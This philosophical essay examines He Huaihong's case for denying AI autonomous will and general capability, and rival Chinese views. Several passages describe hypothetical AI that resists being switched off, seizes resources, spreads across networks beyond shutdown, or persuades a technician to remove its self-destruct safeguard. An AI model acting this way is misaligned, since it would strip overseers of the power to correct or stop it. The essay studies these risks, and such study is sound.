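# He Huaihong's argument for keeping AI a tool without autonomous will

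## He Huaihong and the Chinese debate on AI before 2018

He Huaihong (何怀宏), an ethicist at Peking University, argued in essays from 2018 that people should keep artificial intelligence a tool. He regards superintelligence (超级智能), meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field of thought, as a fundamental threat to humanity. To avert it, he would deny machines both autonomous will and general capability. Autonomous will (自主意志) means that machines set their own ends rather than pursue ends that people give them. General capability means that a single system can do many unrelated kinds of task. The proposal differs from value loading, the plan to build human values into a machine so that it acts well by its own judgment.

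### Minimal ethics

He Huaihong, born in 1954, spent the 1980s mainly studying and translating Western philosophy. The Berggruen Institute's profile *Huaihong He* credits him with ten major translations, including Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* and, as co-translator, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, and Nozick answered by defending a state that does little beyond protecting people from force and fraud. According to the University of British Columbia, the translations had a prominent influence on the study of ethics in China. From the 1990s he wrote more original work, on conscience, ethical principles and the social history of China. He took up the ethics of high technology late in his career.

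He Huaihong's general moral view, minimal ethics (底线伦理), puts a few basic prohibitions that bind everyone before any ideal of the good life. At the 2015 Brookings event *The Chinese Discourse on Moral Decay in the PRC* in Washington, he explained why he had defended such a view since the 1990s. Traditional China, he said, expected its officials to live like sages and expected much less of ordinary people. He argued that a society of equals needs a standard everybody can meet, so it should put basic obligations first and leave the pursuit of the highest values to individuals. Ethics and law at this level, he said, should aim at "preventing the worst things from happening".

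In Brookings' *New Principles* (2015), a chapter of his book on Chinese social ethics, He Huaihong derives the content of the minimum from the golden rule: treat people as people, and therefore do not kill, steal, lie or commit sexual violence. He finds these rules in every religion and legal code, and thinks they are fit for a foundation because they are so primitive. He reads even the sense of what is right, which the ancient Confucian Mencius traced to the feeling of shame, as "first and foremost a prohibition on evil".

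He Huaihong (2008) applied this view in a June newspaper column, *从范美忠风波看道德底线问题*, about Fan Meizhong, a teacher who had run out of his classroom ahead of his pupils during an earthquake and then published a defence of what he had done. Internet users condemned Fan almost unanimously, but many viewers sided with him after he debated a critic, Guo Songmin, on television. He Huaihong argued that each man had in turn crossed the moral baseline. In his view, giving one's life for another is noble, but nobody may demand it as a universal duty, and an office worker who fled in the same way would have earned no blame. A teacher, however, has a professional duty to protect pupils, who are often minors, and Fan did almost nothing for them. Fan made matters worse by defending his flight as a general rule, because he was telling people how he would act next time. Guo violated a different part of the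 baseline, the duty to let others speak, when he interrupted Fan, called him a bastard and a beast, and at one point walked out.

So the minimum includes prohibitions, some duties of aid and the basic duties of one's profession, but not heroism.

Two of He Huaihong's other commitments are relevant to machines. In *终点的回溯*, an article on the political theorist Francis Fukuyama, He Huaihong (2016) reviewed the Western social-contract tradition and concluded that the preservation of life needs to be stated as a separate principle, with priority over the others. In the Brookings chapter, he extends a duty of survival and coexistence to the whole natural world, and assigns this duty to humans alone on the ground that only they have consciousness and reason. He also distrusts speed. He told the Brookings audience that dinosaurs lasted over 100 million years, and wondered whether humans, now the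 most powerful creatures on earth, would last longer.

He Huaihong's 2018 proposal can be read as minimal ethics applied to machines, although he wrote these earlier texts about people, governments and nature. This interpretation explains much of the proposal. Value loading requires somebody to decide which values a machine should have, but minimal ethics leaves most such questions to individuals. A prohibition requires agreement on much less. If preserving life comes first, even a modest chance of everyone dying outweighs a large gain in convenience.

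The fit is imperfect, though, because an engineer could load only the prohibitions into a machine, which would be both minimal ethics and value loading. No ancient code contains the rule "do not build general machines" either. Such a rule has to be justified by the duty to preserve life, and that works only if the machines really are dangerous, so a large part of the case depends on a prediction about technology.

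### Superintelligence and the singularity

The AI systems that Chinese philosophers knew in 2017 were specialised. Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University, explained this in a lecture printed in *Wenhui Daily* (2017), using the example of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind. Go has a small regular board, exact rules and a huge stock of recorded games in a standard format. Few problems in life meet those conditions, which suit deep learning, a method in which a program adjusts the connections of an artificial neural network until its outputs match the examples. Wei compared the branches of AI to cars on a multi-level interchange, each on its own road and unable to help the others. He said a computer could solve any set of simple equations but would fail if given the old schoolroom puzzle in words, in which a cage of chickens and rabbits has ten heads and thirty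 legs and the pupil must work out how many there are of each animal. His description was fair at the time, though general language models have since made it outdated.

A general system would do all these things by itself. In a 2026 interview excerpted by China Daily, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described artificial general intelligence as an information-processing tool that generalises widely and approaches or reaches the human level. By that definition, a machine can be general and still be a tool, so generality and will are separate properties, and He Huaihong's two prohibitions need separate reasons. Superintelligence goes further than general intelligence. Han Shuifa, He Huaihong's colleague at Peking University, wrote in *人工智能时代的人文主义* (2019) of a possible intelligence that would surpass humans in every respect and expose them to the risk of domination, enslavement or even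 extinction.

The singularity (奇点) is the supposed point at which machines improve themselves faster than people can follow or control. In *奇点降临*, Gu Xianfeng (2016), a computer scientist at Stony Brook University in New York, distinguished this from a looser use of the word, for the moment when AI catches up with human intelligence, which most scientists thought very distant. Gu reserved the word for the moment when a computer can design a better computer, or a program can produce a stronger program. After that, hardware and software would evolve by themselves, and humans would no longer lead the process. He thought deep learning was close to this point or already past it, because a network changes its own connections as it learns. This conclusion seems too quick, because a network that adjusts its weights gets better at its task but still learns by a procedure its designers wrote. Gu himself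 conceded that the basic learning mechanism had improved little.

The idea of superintelligence had reached a wide Chinese public before AlphaGo did. In February 2015, a translation of a long blog essay on the road to superintelligence, by the American writer Tim Urban, spread on the messaging service WeChat. The essay ended by comparing the arrival of a superintelligence to that of an all-powerful god and asking whether the god would be kind. Wang Weilian (2015), then at Carnegie Mellon University, was unimpressed. In *奇点理论*, Wang traced the notion to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and complained of hand-drawn charts with no data behind them. The philosopher Luciano Floridi is as dismissive. In *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI*, he calls such scenarios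 distracting at best and irresponsible at worst, and holds that AI acts successfully without being intelligent at all.

The best-known philosophical case for worry is Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), and it does not depend on how intelligence is defined. Bostrom argued that we can infer almost nothing about a machine's goals from how capable it is, so a brilliant machine could have the final goal of making paperclips. But nearly any final goal is easier to reach for a machine that stays in operation, keeps its goal unchanged, improves itself and acquires resources. Even without malice or consciousness, a machine with a harmless-looking goal would therefore have reason to resist being switched off and to take what people need to live. If it also improved quickly, it might be too powerful to correct by the time anyone noticed. Bostrom divided the possible remedies into limiting what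 a machine can do and shaping its goals, which includes value loading. His Chinese readers also saw that value loading is difficult. Hou Naizhen's survey of Chinese work on AI ethics, *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (2022), reports Wang Tian'en's 2020 argument that people find it hard enough to say what values they should have themselves, and harder still to say which ones to install in a machine.

### AlphaGo, the state plan and a first call for limits

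In March 2016 AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Two of China's best-known players, Nie Weiping and Ke Jie, had predicted an easy win for Lee, and Lee himself had said that losing even one game would count as failure. The news site 环球网 (Huanqiu) called this first victory a bombshell that had shaken the whole world. In January 2017 Master, an online version of the program, beat 60 Chinese and Korean players, and in May AlphaGo beat Ke Jie three games to none in the Chinese town of Wuzhen.

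Humanists and scientists discussed the result at a round table in Shanghai that July. In *Wenhui Daily*'s report, *人工智能* (2017), Yu Hai observed that many people now feared for human dignity, but said that it had already taken blows from Copernicus, Marx and Freud. He added that what AI could do was still very limited. The next day's *Wenhui Daily* carried the exchange with the audience, which turned to the question of will. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had predicted that inorganic beings would replace organic ones, and Yu argued that this tacitly assumed machines would become conscious. He said the prediction failed without that assumption, and he trusted future humans not to let their own creation destroy them. Jiang Xiaoyuan expected conscious machines to bring mostly uncertain risks. Lin Longnian, a scientist who was generally more hopeful, conceded that a conscious robot built to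 preserve its own body would do its utmost to survive.

Gu had already argued against the reassurance that a machine without a self or free will is nothing to fear. He proposed judging whether a system has a self by observing it from outside, as a black box. If it protects itself and resists harm, it should be treated as having one. By this test, computer viruses have a rudimentary self, since they copy themselves wherever they can. Gu suggested imagining a system that combined a virus's drive with AlphaGo's ability and was stored across a network, as Bitcoin's records are. Shutting it down would require every government, private body and religious organisation on earth to act together.

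This is loose as engineering, because skill at Go doesn't help a program hide on a network, but it is more useful philosophically. A virus copies itself because a programmer wrote it to, so Gu's monster is dangerous even though it has no will of its own in He Huaihong's sense. In Hou's summary, Duan Weiwen held in 2017 that AI only imitates the functions of a subject, without self-awareness or free will, and should be called a "pseudo-subject". Duan concluded that responsibility lies with the people who design and control such systems. If that is right, a ban on autonomous will leaves much of the danger in place, and limits on capability, or on the people who use it, have to address what remains.

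In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which sets out three steps towards a world-leading position by 2030. Investment was also growing. 环球网 counted 107 Chinese AI projects that raised about 20.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2017, 48.6 per cent more than in all of 2016. The word "ethics" occurs some fifteen times in the plan, by Hou's count, and the State Council listed laws and ethical norms among the "guarantee measures" (保障措施) for AI development. Hou dates the flourishing of Chinese research on AI ethics from this document. The plan gave philosophers a reason to write and an official audience, but its goals were easier to reconcile with norms for safe, reliable and controllable AI than with a rule against general capability, which would have prevented part of what the plan was meant to achieve.

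Du Yanyong had proposed limits of that kind before the plan. His article on AI safety appeared in September 2016, half a year after Lee Sedol's defeat, in the journal *哲学动态* (Philosophical Trends), which published Zhao Tingyang's better-known essay on the subject in 2018. According to Hou, Du recommended designing ethics into AI products, restricting what people use AI for, and restricting its level of intelligence. He argued that developing AI brings risks nobody can foresee, even if machines never surpass human beings in the way the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned.

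He Huaihong was therefore not the first to suggest in Chinese print that machines be held back. Du's case is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if superintelligence never comes. It also relies less exclusively on limits, since it includes ethical design, which is close to value loading. Its weakness is the idea of a level of intelligence. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, so it is hard to say whether it was above or below any line Du might have drawn. A limit on generality avoids this difficulty, because a Go program could become as strong as its makers liked as long as it only played Go.

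## The 2018 argument against autonomous and general machines

He Huaihong argued for limits on AI in two essays that the Shanghai journal *探索与争鸣* (Exploration and Free Views) published in 2018. The earlier essay, *人物、人际与人机关系* (Relations between People and Things, between People, and between People and Machines), considers AI from an ethical standpoint. The later one, *奇点临近：福音还是噩耗* (The Singularity Is Near: Good News or Bad?), discusses what he calls in the subtitle the greatest challenge AI may bring.

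### People, things and machines

He Huaihong's general ethics already separates two of the three relations named in the earlier essay's title, the one between people and things and the one between people. People may owe restraint to an animal or a forest, which owes them nothing in return. Duties between people are mutual, because whatever the golden rule requires of one person, that person can require of everyone else. It also helps that people are roughly equal in power. Thomas Hobbes, a founder of the social-contract tradition, observed that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others, so everybody has a reason to keep the peace.

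By these standards, an intelligent machine fits neither pattern. People make it, own it and switch it off, as they do with things, but it does what only people used to do, such as answering questions and making decisions. Humans control animals and tools largely by being cleverer, so a machine cleverer than its makers could reverse that relation. The machine would not be an equal either. It might not share human vulnerability, in which case it would have no reason to want the peace that Hobbes described.

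Some evidence suggests that people do experience such machines as a third category. Hou describes experiments with Jiajia, a conversational robot built at the University of Science and Technology of China, in which participants did not mistake the robot for a human being but clearly felt that it was neither a person nor a thing. Chen Xiaoping, who discussed the result in 2020, thought that a third category of being might emerge. He added that people usually do not care whether the emotion a robot displays is real. This is evidence about people's reactions, and a child may feel much the same about a doll. It does suggest that philosophers' arguments alone won't make users regard machines as things.

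In *反思機器人的道德擬人主義*, Ho Tsung-hsing (2020) rejects the inference that the rules for people should apply to a machine because it acts like a person. Ho, a philosopher at National Chung Cheng University in Taiwan, starts from P. F. Strawson's account of the attitudes people take to one another within a relationship, such as resentment and gratitude. Robots lack personhood and cannot take part in such relationships, so Ho argues that they need stricter limits than people when they act paternalistically, that is, when they override someone's wishes for that person's own good. If a friend hides your cigarettes, you can be angry, the friend can apologise, and the friendship partly makes sense of the interference. None of this is possible with a robot. Ho's conclusion covers only paternalistic actions and does not address how capable robots should be, but it supports a point that He Huaihong also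 needs, which is that human-like behaviour does not entitle a machine to the same freedom to act as a person.

The division into three relations is open to an objection, however. *The Discursive Paradox of AI Criticism* argues that talk of "people and machines" hides how technology changes relations between people, and asks why a killing by a robot should cause more panic than a murder by a human. The objection seems right for a machine that only carries out instructions. If a hospital's program gives a wrong diagnosis, the patient's complaint is against the hospital and the company that sold the program, and the existing ethics of relations between people covers it. A separate relation between people and machines becomes hard to avoid only when the machine has goals of its own. The comparison is therefore a better argument against autonomous will than against general capability.

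### Why superintelligence comes first

*奇点临近* is also the Chinese title of *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book in which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil welcomed the prospect of the singularity. Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines, defeat most diseases and live far longer. He Huaihong questions that optimism in his title.

His ranking of harms fits the priority he gives to preserving life. People who lose their jobs or privacy to machines, or are treated unfairly by them, can still pass laws, change the machines or get rid of them, but nobody could correct the mistake if a superintelligence destroyed humanity or took control of it. Superintelligence could therefore deserve first place even if it is less likely and further off than the other harms.

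The usual argument that it could arrive suddenly is that machines could improve themselves. Each round of improvement would leave the system better equipped for the next, as Harris explains in a summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Thorstad doubts that the process would keep its pace, partly because good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

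He Huaihong's argument requires superintelligence to be reachable, but it does not require an intelligence explosion. Slower progress would give people more time to notice trouble and stop, which makes his case less urgent. But a society that spent fifty years building machines superior to people in nearly every field could still end up unable to control them.

Those who welcome the singularity will say that he counts only the losses. A machine that could cure cancer would save many lives, and preserving life is supposed to come first. His other work offers two replies. The first comes from minimal ethics, which leaves the pursuit of the highest values to individuals. People who dream of living for ever may risk their own lives in the attempt, but not everyone else's. The second concerns progress. He Huaihong (2021), in *Within the Limits of Human Nature*, an essay on technology and the humanities,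 calls endless progress in a single direction a modern myth that pushes technology beyond what people can control and moral ideals beyond what they can bear. He suggests considering a path of cyclical improvement and constant rebalancing. He would also have people turn from mastering things and satisfying material desires towards a richer life of the mind.

The reply from minimal ethics is the stronger of the two because it works even against someone who loves progress. But it doesn't resolve the case of the cancer patient, who has no interest in immortality and asks only for the preservation of life. To answer the patient, He Huaihong would have to say that specialised programs could find most of the cures. That may be true, but it is a claim about medicine and engineering that ethics cannot settle.

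### The argument in premises

The steps of the argument follow in order. This report infers the premises marked as supplied from He Huaihong's conclusion, which does not follow without them.

1. Preserving human life takes priority over other goals.
2. People's power over things has outgrown their power to control themselves.
3. A superintelligence would threaten humanity at its foundations.
4. *Supplied:* Once such a machine existed, people could not count on correcting it or switching it off.
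5. *Supplied:* General capability and autonomous will are the two properties that would turn a useful machine into such a threat.
6. *Supplied:* Nobody knows how to build values into a machine reliably enough to stake human survival on them.
7. *Supplied:* Specialised tools can provide enough of AI's benefits to make giving up the rest an acceptable price.

Therefore people should deny machines autonomous will and general capability, and keep them as tools.

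The priority of life comes from He Huaihong's 2016 article on Fukuyama. In the 2018 essays, his main claim is that superintelligence is a threat. In the 2021 essay, he starts from the imbalance between humanity's power over things and its self-control, and adds that the great dangers ahead may come from humanity itself. That imbalance makes a policy of building first and managing later look reckless.

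Premise 5, on the two dangerous properties, is the easiest to challenge. If a machine is dangerous only when it has both general capability and a will, forbidding either one would be enough, and forbidding both gives up benefits unnecessarily. If either property is dangerous alone, both prohibitions are necessary, but He Huaihong needs a separate argument for each. The most charitable reading is that people should fear the combination, and that two barriers are safer than one because either might fail, a principle engineers also use when designing reactors.

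### What He Huaihong would limit

He Huaihong would regulate what machines can do before trying to teach them what to value. He would give them no autonomous will and keep them specialised, small and, as far as possible, non-violent.

Size and violence matter because the other two limits leave gaps. People can unplug a system that fits in one building, but not the program that Gu imagined, which was stored across a whole network. A machine can also kill people without having general capability or a will of its own. A missile's targeting system does one job, and officers choose its ends. However, the limits on size and violence are hard to define. "Small" could refer to a machine's hardware or to its reach, and a compact program can run a large power grid. It is also unclear whether a limit on violence would cover a program that designs weapons but uses no violence itself.

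The limits apply to people, since a machine without a will has no duties. They apply first to those who design and pay for machines, but competing companies are unlikely to hold back unless governments make them. Governments face the same difficulty, because a superintelligence built in one country would endanger every other. A state that obeyed the rule alone would give up the benefits and keep most of the risk. The proposal therefore requires an agreement among all the states able to build such a machine. The premise about self-control is a problem here, because the proposal depends on human restraint and He Huaihong himself thinks humans have too little of it.

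Limits need less agreement than value loading and are easier to check, although value loading would let people keep the general machines. An inspector can find out whether a machine is connected to weapons, or whether a program sold for reading X-rays also writes contracts. A mistake in a machine's values may stay hidden until the machine acts on it, and by then the machine may be too powerful to correct. A machine that acts on its own judgment will also sometimes overrule the people around it. This may be welcome if its values are sound, but nobody can be sure beforehand that they are.

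Value loading has one advantage over He Huaihong's proposal, which is that a machine with some values might refuse to help a poisoner. Xie, in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, argues that AI has instrumental rationality, the ability to find means to an end, but lacks value rationality, the ability to judge whether the end is worth pursuing. Xie concludes that AI will not replace people but that its misuse could destroy them. He Huaihong's tools would also lack value rationality, so they would serve any user. Keeping them specialised and away from violence reduces the damage a bad user can do, but it doesn't give them any ground for refusing.

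### Four machines

The two main limits come apart when applied to particular machines.

| Machine | General capability? | Sets its own ends? | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Go program | No | No | Neither limit |
| A general question-answering system | Yes | No | The limit on generality |
| A specialised machine that sets its own ends | No | Yes | The limit on will |
| A general machine that sets its own ends | Yes | Yes | Both limits |

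The Go program chooses its moves, often better than any human, but people have set its goal, which is to win. A specialised machine with a will might be a greenhouse controller that can only adjust heat, light and water, but decides for itself whether to grow tomatoes, save electricity or let the plants die. It would be a nuisance but hardly a threat to humanity. The limit on will still rules it out, and the best reason is that the habit of building such machines would be dangerous with more capable ones.

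The question-answering system is the most awkward case. It has no ends of its own and only answers what people ask, so it counts as a tool. The rule "keep AI a tool" would permit it, but "no general capability" forbids it. He Huaihong holds both, so he needs a reason to ban some tools. The obvious reason is that this system could easily be turned into the last machine in the table. It can already reason about any subject, so someone would only have to give it a standing goal and the means to act on it, whereas a Go program would have to become a different kind of machine.

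### Whether the danger requires a will

If somebody takes that step and tells a general machine to make as many paperclips as possible, the machine has no autonomous will in He Huaihong's sense, because people gave it this goal. If Bostrom is right, it could still resist being switched off and take the resources people need. A badly chosen goal is then enough to cause a disaster that a ban on autonomous will would not prevent.

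He Huaihong could widen the definition of a will to cover any machine that adds ends to the one it was given. The paperclip machine would then have a will, because it has added ends such as staying in operation. But so would any program that plans. A navigation program asked for the way to the airport adds the end of reaching the motorway first, and nobody would call this a will. A narrower definition works better: a machine has a will when, in pursuing an end from any source, it resists being corrected or stopped by the people responsible for it. The paperclip machine then has a will and the navigation program does not. This definition has the advantage of relying on resistance, which people can observe, rather than consciousness. But designers could not tell in advance whether they were obeying the rule, since the resistance might appear only when somebody tried to stop the machine.

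The better reply relies on the limit on generality. To turn the world into paperclips, a machine would have to understand factories, money, people and its own off switch. A specialised machine with the same goal could run a wire-bending press too fast, but somebody would turn it off. This answers Bostrom's example without any claim about will. It also makes the argument depend mostly on generality, although much of the proposal's appeal comes from the fear of a machine with its own purposes. The reply doesn't cover specialised machines in dangerous fields, such as a program that designs viruses. For those, He Huaihong has to rely on the limit on violence, which would have to cover the design of weapons as well as their use.

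### Whether a will could arise unplanned

Designers can obey a rule against autonomous will only if they are the ones who put a will into the machine, and some philosophers and scientists expect it to come with capability. In the interview excerpted by China Daily, Zeng Yi describes superintelligence as a life-like entity that would develop autonomous consciousness. The philosopher Sven Bernecker, quoted in Fudan University's report on a forum about superintelligence, thinks cognitive autonomy in machines would blur "the lines between creator and creation". Machines could become autonomous even more easily under a weaker definition. In a 2020 article summarised by Hou, Wu Tongli holds that an AI has real autonomy if it can judge a situation independently and reach decisions by adjusting how it uses its rules. A machine could meet that test without choosing any of its own ends.

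Others think a will cannot arise in this way at all. Tian (2025), in *The Moral Prospects Between Humans and AI Agents*, compares the intentionality of machines, or the way a mind is directed at something, with that of bats. Tian concludes that AI agents lack subjecthood and so can never become more than tools. *Rethinking the Singularity Theory of Artificial Intelligence Based on ChatGPT* argues that people believe in the singularity because they treat data as experience and algorithms as consciousness. They leave out the social and historical content of human intelligence, it argues, and so mistake a machine's automatic operation for autonomy.

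The distinction between automatic and autonomous is sound, and it is a useful reminder not to assume that every clever program has purposes, but it is less reassuring than it seems. If Tian is right, a rule against autonomous will forbids something impossible, and the paperclip machine is just as dangerous as before, because it does not need to be a subject to do harm. If Zeng is right, nobody can obey the rule simply by leaving the will out, and the only way to prevent a will is to stop capability from growing far enough to produce one.

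In both cases the limit on generality matters most in practice, and this suggests He Huaihong's best reply. Nobody knows whether a will can arise unplanned, or at what level of capability. When a mistake could be fatal to everyone, people should stay well below the level where a will might arise, and specialised machines are well below it.

This reply works only if there is somewhere to stop. If narrow AI shades into general AI and then into superintelligence by tiny steps, any line will look arbitrary, and someone will always have a reason to move it a little further. Yang (2025) disputes that picture in *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis*. Yang compares the development of AI to a rock with fissures that have not yet broken through, and looks for the breaks using several contrasts, including tool versus agent. A deep break between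 specialised and general systems would help He Huaihong, because governments could hold a line there. A later break, between general systems and superintelligence, would help him much less. It would suggest that people could have general tools without the danger, and he would then have to explain why they should give those tools up.

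## Replies and rival proposals from Chinese philosophers, 2018 to 2022

### The Berggruen meetings

He Huaihong published his two essays just as Chinese philosophers and AI scientists were starting to meet regularly. From late 2017, the Berggruen Institute, an American foundation, organised dialogues and workshops for them through its China Center in Beijing. On 27 December 2017 Chen Xiaoping, whose team built the robot Jiajia, gave a lecture at Peking University, and the philosopher Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences responded. According to the Institute's *Peking University and the China Center Workshop*, Zhao asked whether people need AI to work for them or to think for them. More than forty people attended, but the Institute does not name He Huaihong among them.

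A later workshop with sixteen speakers was calmer in tone than He Huaihong's essays. In the Berggruen Institute's *When AI Meets Chinese Philosophers*, the participants took it as a fact that AI could not yet threaten human existence. The scientists thought working out a digital ethics was the most urgent task, and the discussion focused on biased algorithms and cyberattacks. He Huaihong could accept all of this except the priorities, and could reply that if present systems are harmless, that is a reason to set limits now, while people still can.

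He Huaihong became a Berggruen Institute fellow for 2019–2020. In March 2020 the Citic Press Group published a Chinese volume that grew out of the meetings, and he is one of its 17 contributors. *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the institute's announcement of the book, translates the title of his chapter, 回到轴心时代思考人工智能, as "Think about Artificial Intelligence as if We're Back in the Axial Age". The Axial Age is the philosopher Karl Jaspers's name for the centuries around 500 BC, when Confucius, the Buddha and the first Greek philosophers taught. The chapter's title suggests that He Huaihong was looking to those teachers for the self-control he finds missing today, which would fit his 2021 essay on technology and the humanities, but it does not show whether he changed his proposal.

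The English edition, which Song (2021) edited for Springer, is smaller. It contains reflections by nine Chinese philosophers, but the library catalogue entry that gives this number does not list their names, so it is unclear whether He Huaihong is one of them.

Few of He Huaihong's colleagues seem to have argued with him directly. Han never names him, although the two worked in the same department, and Hou mentions no reply to him in summarizing Zhao, Peng Guoxiang, Fang Xudong and Chen. Their arguments still apply to his proposal, and his other writings suggest how he might answer them.

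### Zhao Tingyang's self-destruct program

Zhao comes closest to sharing He Huaihong's fear. Zhao's 2018 essay separates AI's near dangers from a remote, fatal one. One near danger is unemployment, which Zhao thinks would take the meaning out of people's lives even if machines produced plenty for everybody. Another is that people might stop needing one another. The fatal danger, in Hou's summary, is a machine that can invent a language and reflect on its own system as a whole. Such a machine would be like a god, and humans would lose their place in the world.

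Zhao's criterion would therefore allow a general question-answering system as long as it could not examine and question the rules it runs on, and so permit many useful machines that He Huaihong would forbid. But it is harder to apply than a limit on how many unrelated jobs a machine can do. A machine that can discuss any subject can also discuss its own rules, and an inspector would have to decide whether this amounted to reflection.

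Zhao also proposed safeguards, which Ding lists for English readers in *The Bostrom of China?*: a practically unlimited supply of energy, so that people and a superintelligence would not have to compete for resources; a kind of bomb inside the system that would destroy it if it tried to alter its own program; and a new world political order.

The energy supply would help only with a machine whose needs are limited. Bostrom's paperclip machine would use whatever energy it got and still need all the iron. The bomb has a different weakness. Han observes that machines able to copy themselves could surely also upgrade the programs people had imposed on them, and might discard the moral ones. A machine that can reflect on its whole system could presumably also find the bomb's trigger and get round it without changing its own program, for instance by persuading a technician to remove it. He Huaihong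 would probably say that people should not build a machine that needs a bomb inside it. He could still accept the bomb as an extra barrier in case the limits he proposes failed.

Zhao's political proposal, *tianxia* ("all under heaven"), is more useful to He Huaihong. At the 2017 meeting, Zhao called AI's use in weapons its most dangerous threat and proposed *tianxia* as a global power that would restrain high-risk actions. He Huaihong needs something like this even more than Zhao does, because his limits on AI fail if a single capable state ignores them. But a world order is a lot to ask for. Minimal ethics points towards a treaty with one or two prohibitions, which states with very different ideals could sign. Zhao could reply that no state will trust the others to keep such a treaty unless some power stands above them all, and He Huaihong would find this hard to dismiss because he has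 a low opinion of human self-control.

### Machines as friends

Peng (2020) rejects the idea that AI should be only a tool. He starts from the old Chinese doctrine of the unity of all things, which the Confucian Wang Yangming used to extend the sympathy people feel for their families to animals, plants and even stones. Peng thinks this doctrine rules out anthropocentrism, the view that human beings and their interests come first. He regards anthropocentrism as the hidden premise behind the fear of conscious machines, and argues that anyone who starts from it has already excluded a shared future with them. He thinks people should see an AI with consciousness and feelings as a human-like creature that might turn out to be a friend.

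Zhu Cheng also argued from the doctrine in 2020 and concluded that AI is one with humanity partly because it extends the human will. A good tool does this too, so the doctrine alone does not determine whether AI should remain a tool.

He Huaihong can also reply that his fear doesn't depend on putting humans first. A machine that took over the resources people live on would take them from elephants and forests too, and he extends the duty of coexistence to the whole natural world. Peng concludes only that a conscious machine need not be a threat. He Huaihong can accept this, because his argument requires only a serious chance that it would be one. His rule also applies before there is a conscious machine to befriend, and not making such a machine doesn't wrong it.

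Peng's objection becomes much stronger if consciousness arises unplanned. Owners who kept following the rule to keep AI a tool would then be treating a creature with feelings as property. He Huaihong gives humans a special responsibility because he thinks only they have consciousness and reason, and that justification would fail if a machine were conscious. To be consistent, he would have to favor making no more of these machines and treating the existing ones decently, which goes beyond what the rule requires.

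A milder form of the problem could come sooner. Dai Yibin, also in 2020, denied that robots have mental states and therefore that they can be moral agents. But Dai thought a care robot that had learned language might gain some moral standing through its relationship with an old person. He Huaihong could accept this, because people can have a duty to treat a thing carefully without letting it choose its own ends.

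### Whether a restricted machine is still intelligent

Fang's objection began as a criticism of another philosopher, JeeLoo Liu. In *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, which appeared in English in 2017 and in Chinese a year later, Liu set out three rules for robots, taken from virtues in the *Analects*. A robot must above all fulfil its assigned role. If it has other options, it must not do what people would most dislike. And where the first two rules permit, it must help people who are trying to become better people and refuse to help anyone do evil. If both acting and not acting would harm somebody, Liu would generally prefer the robot not to act. A robot driving a runaway tram should steer it away from five people and towards one, because driving is its role, but a robot standing by the track should do nothing.

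Liu's first rule and He Huaihong's limit on generality are both largely meant to keep a machine to its job. Liu relies on an instruction that the machine has to understand and obey, whereas He Huaihong would build the machine without the ability to do anything else. However, Liu's third rule gives a machine a ground for refusing to help a poisoner, which He Huaihong's tools lack.

Fang argued that people could keep a robot from acting on its own judgment in this way only by keeping its intelligence very low, and that the result would be a mere machine, not artificial intelligence. If this objection works against Liu, it works even better against He Huaihong, who restricts machines more. He has two replies. The first is that the name doesn't matter, since patients won't mind whether a program that reads X-rays well is called intelligent. The second is that Fang confuses how well a machine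 thinks with how freely it chooses its ends, which are separate abilities, as AlphaGo showed by playing Go brilliantly without choosing any ends.

Fang's other criticism, which is harder to answer, is that a robot which puts its role first would be indifferent to morality. Fang contrasted such a robot with the people in a famous passage of *Mencius*, where anyone who sees a small child about to fall into a well feels alarm and pity, and tries to help. A specialised machine would let the child fall unless rescuing children were its job. He Huaihong could reply that the duty belongs to the people nearby, who can build an alarm for the well. But his proposal would still have a real weakness in emergencies that nobody foresaw, where independent judgment is most valuable.

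Wu Tongli criticized Liu on different grounds. He objected to what he called ideal rule-ism, the belief that someone can write rules for every moral situation and that a robot will be safe if it follows them strictly. Under Liu's rules, for example, a self-driving car must protect its passengers first, even when the pedestrian in front of it is a child or a pregnant woman. He Huaihong largely escapes this criticism because his prohibitions govern which machines people may build, so they need not cover everything that could happen on a road.

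Confucian texts can also support value loading. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, takes her title from a line in the *Analects* and argues that people and machines can live in harmony only if the machines, too, receive some form of moral instruction. He Huaihong could instead conclude from the same line that people should cultivate nobility in themselves and keep machines as tools.

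### Keeping up with the machines

Han argues that people should respond to superintelligence by improving along with their machines. He asks the reader to imagine the earliest modern humans debating whether to cook their food. Cooking would change their bodies and brains and make some of them cleverer than the rest. Houses would end their way of life, and clothes would change their idea of beauty. If they had managed to refuse all this, nobody today would be able to discuss the question. Han thinks that people who want to stop human development now are making the refusal that these ancestors, luckily, did not make.

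He is struck that writing about AI often imagines people building ever stronger machines, while human intellect never improves, until the machines rule them. He argues that if the progress of machines is unstoppable, so is that of people, who can use gene editing, implants and direct connections between brain and computer. In his view, proposals to halt the development of autonomous AI, find a way to control it in advance or give it moral ideas are based mostly on imagination. He thinks the strongest reason for confidence is that people have so far always decided the direction in which AI develops.

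He Huaihong could reply that cooking could not have killed everyone, and that connecting brains to computers exposes the brain itself to the danger. Han himself lists the risk that somebody could use a hidden back door to control a person's brain. He Huaihong could add that building a strong machine does not make its builders equally strong, since AlphaGo's programmers could not have beaten Lee Sedol. Han also argues that if people stopped developing, AI would stay at its present level and so could not threaten anyone. This is true only while people are the ones improving AI, and those who fear a singularity expect AI to start improving itself. He Huaihong could agree with Han that the power to decide where AI is going is humanity's best protection, and say that his limits are meant to preserve that power.

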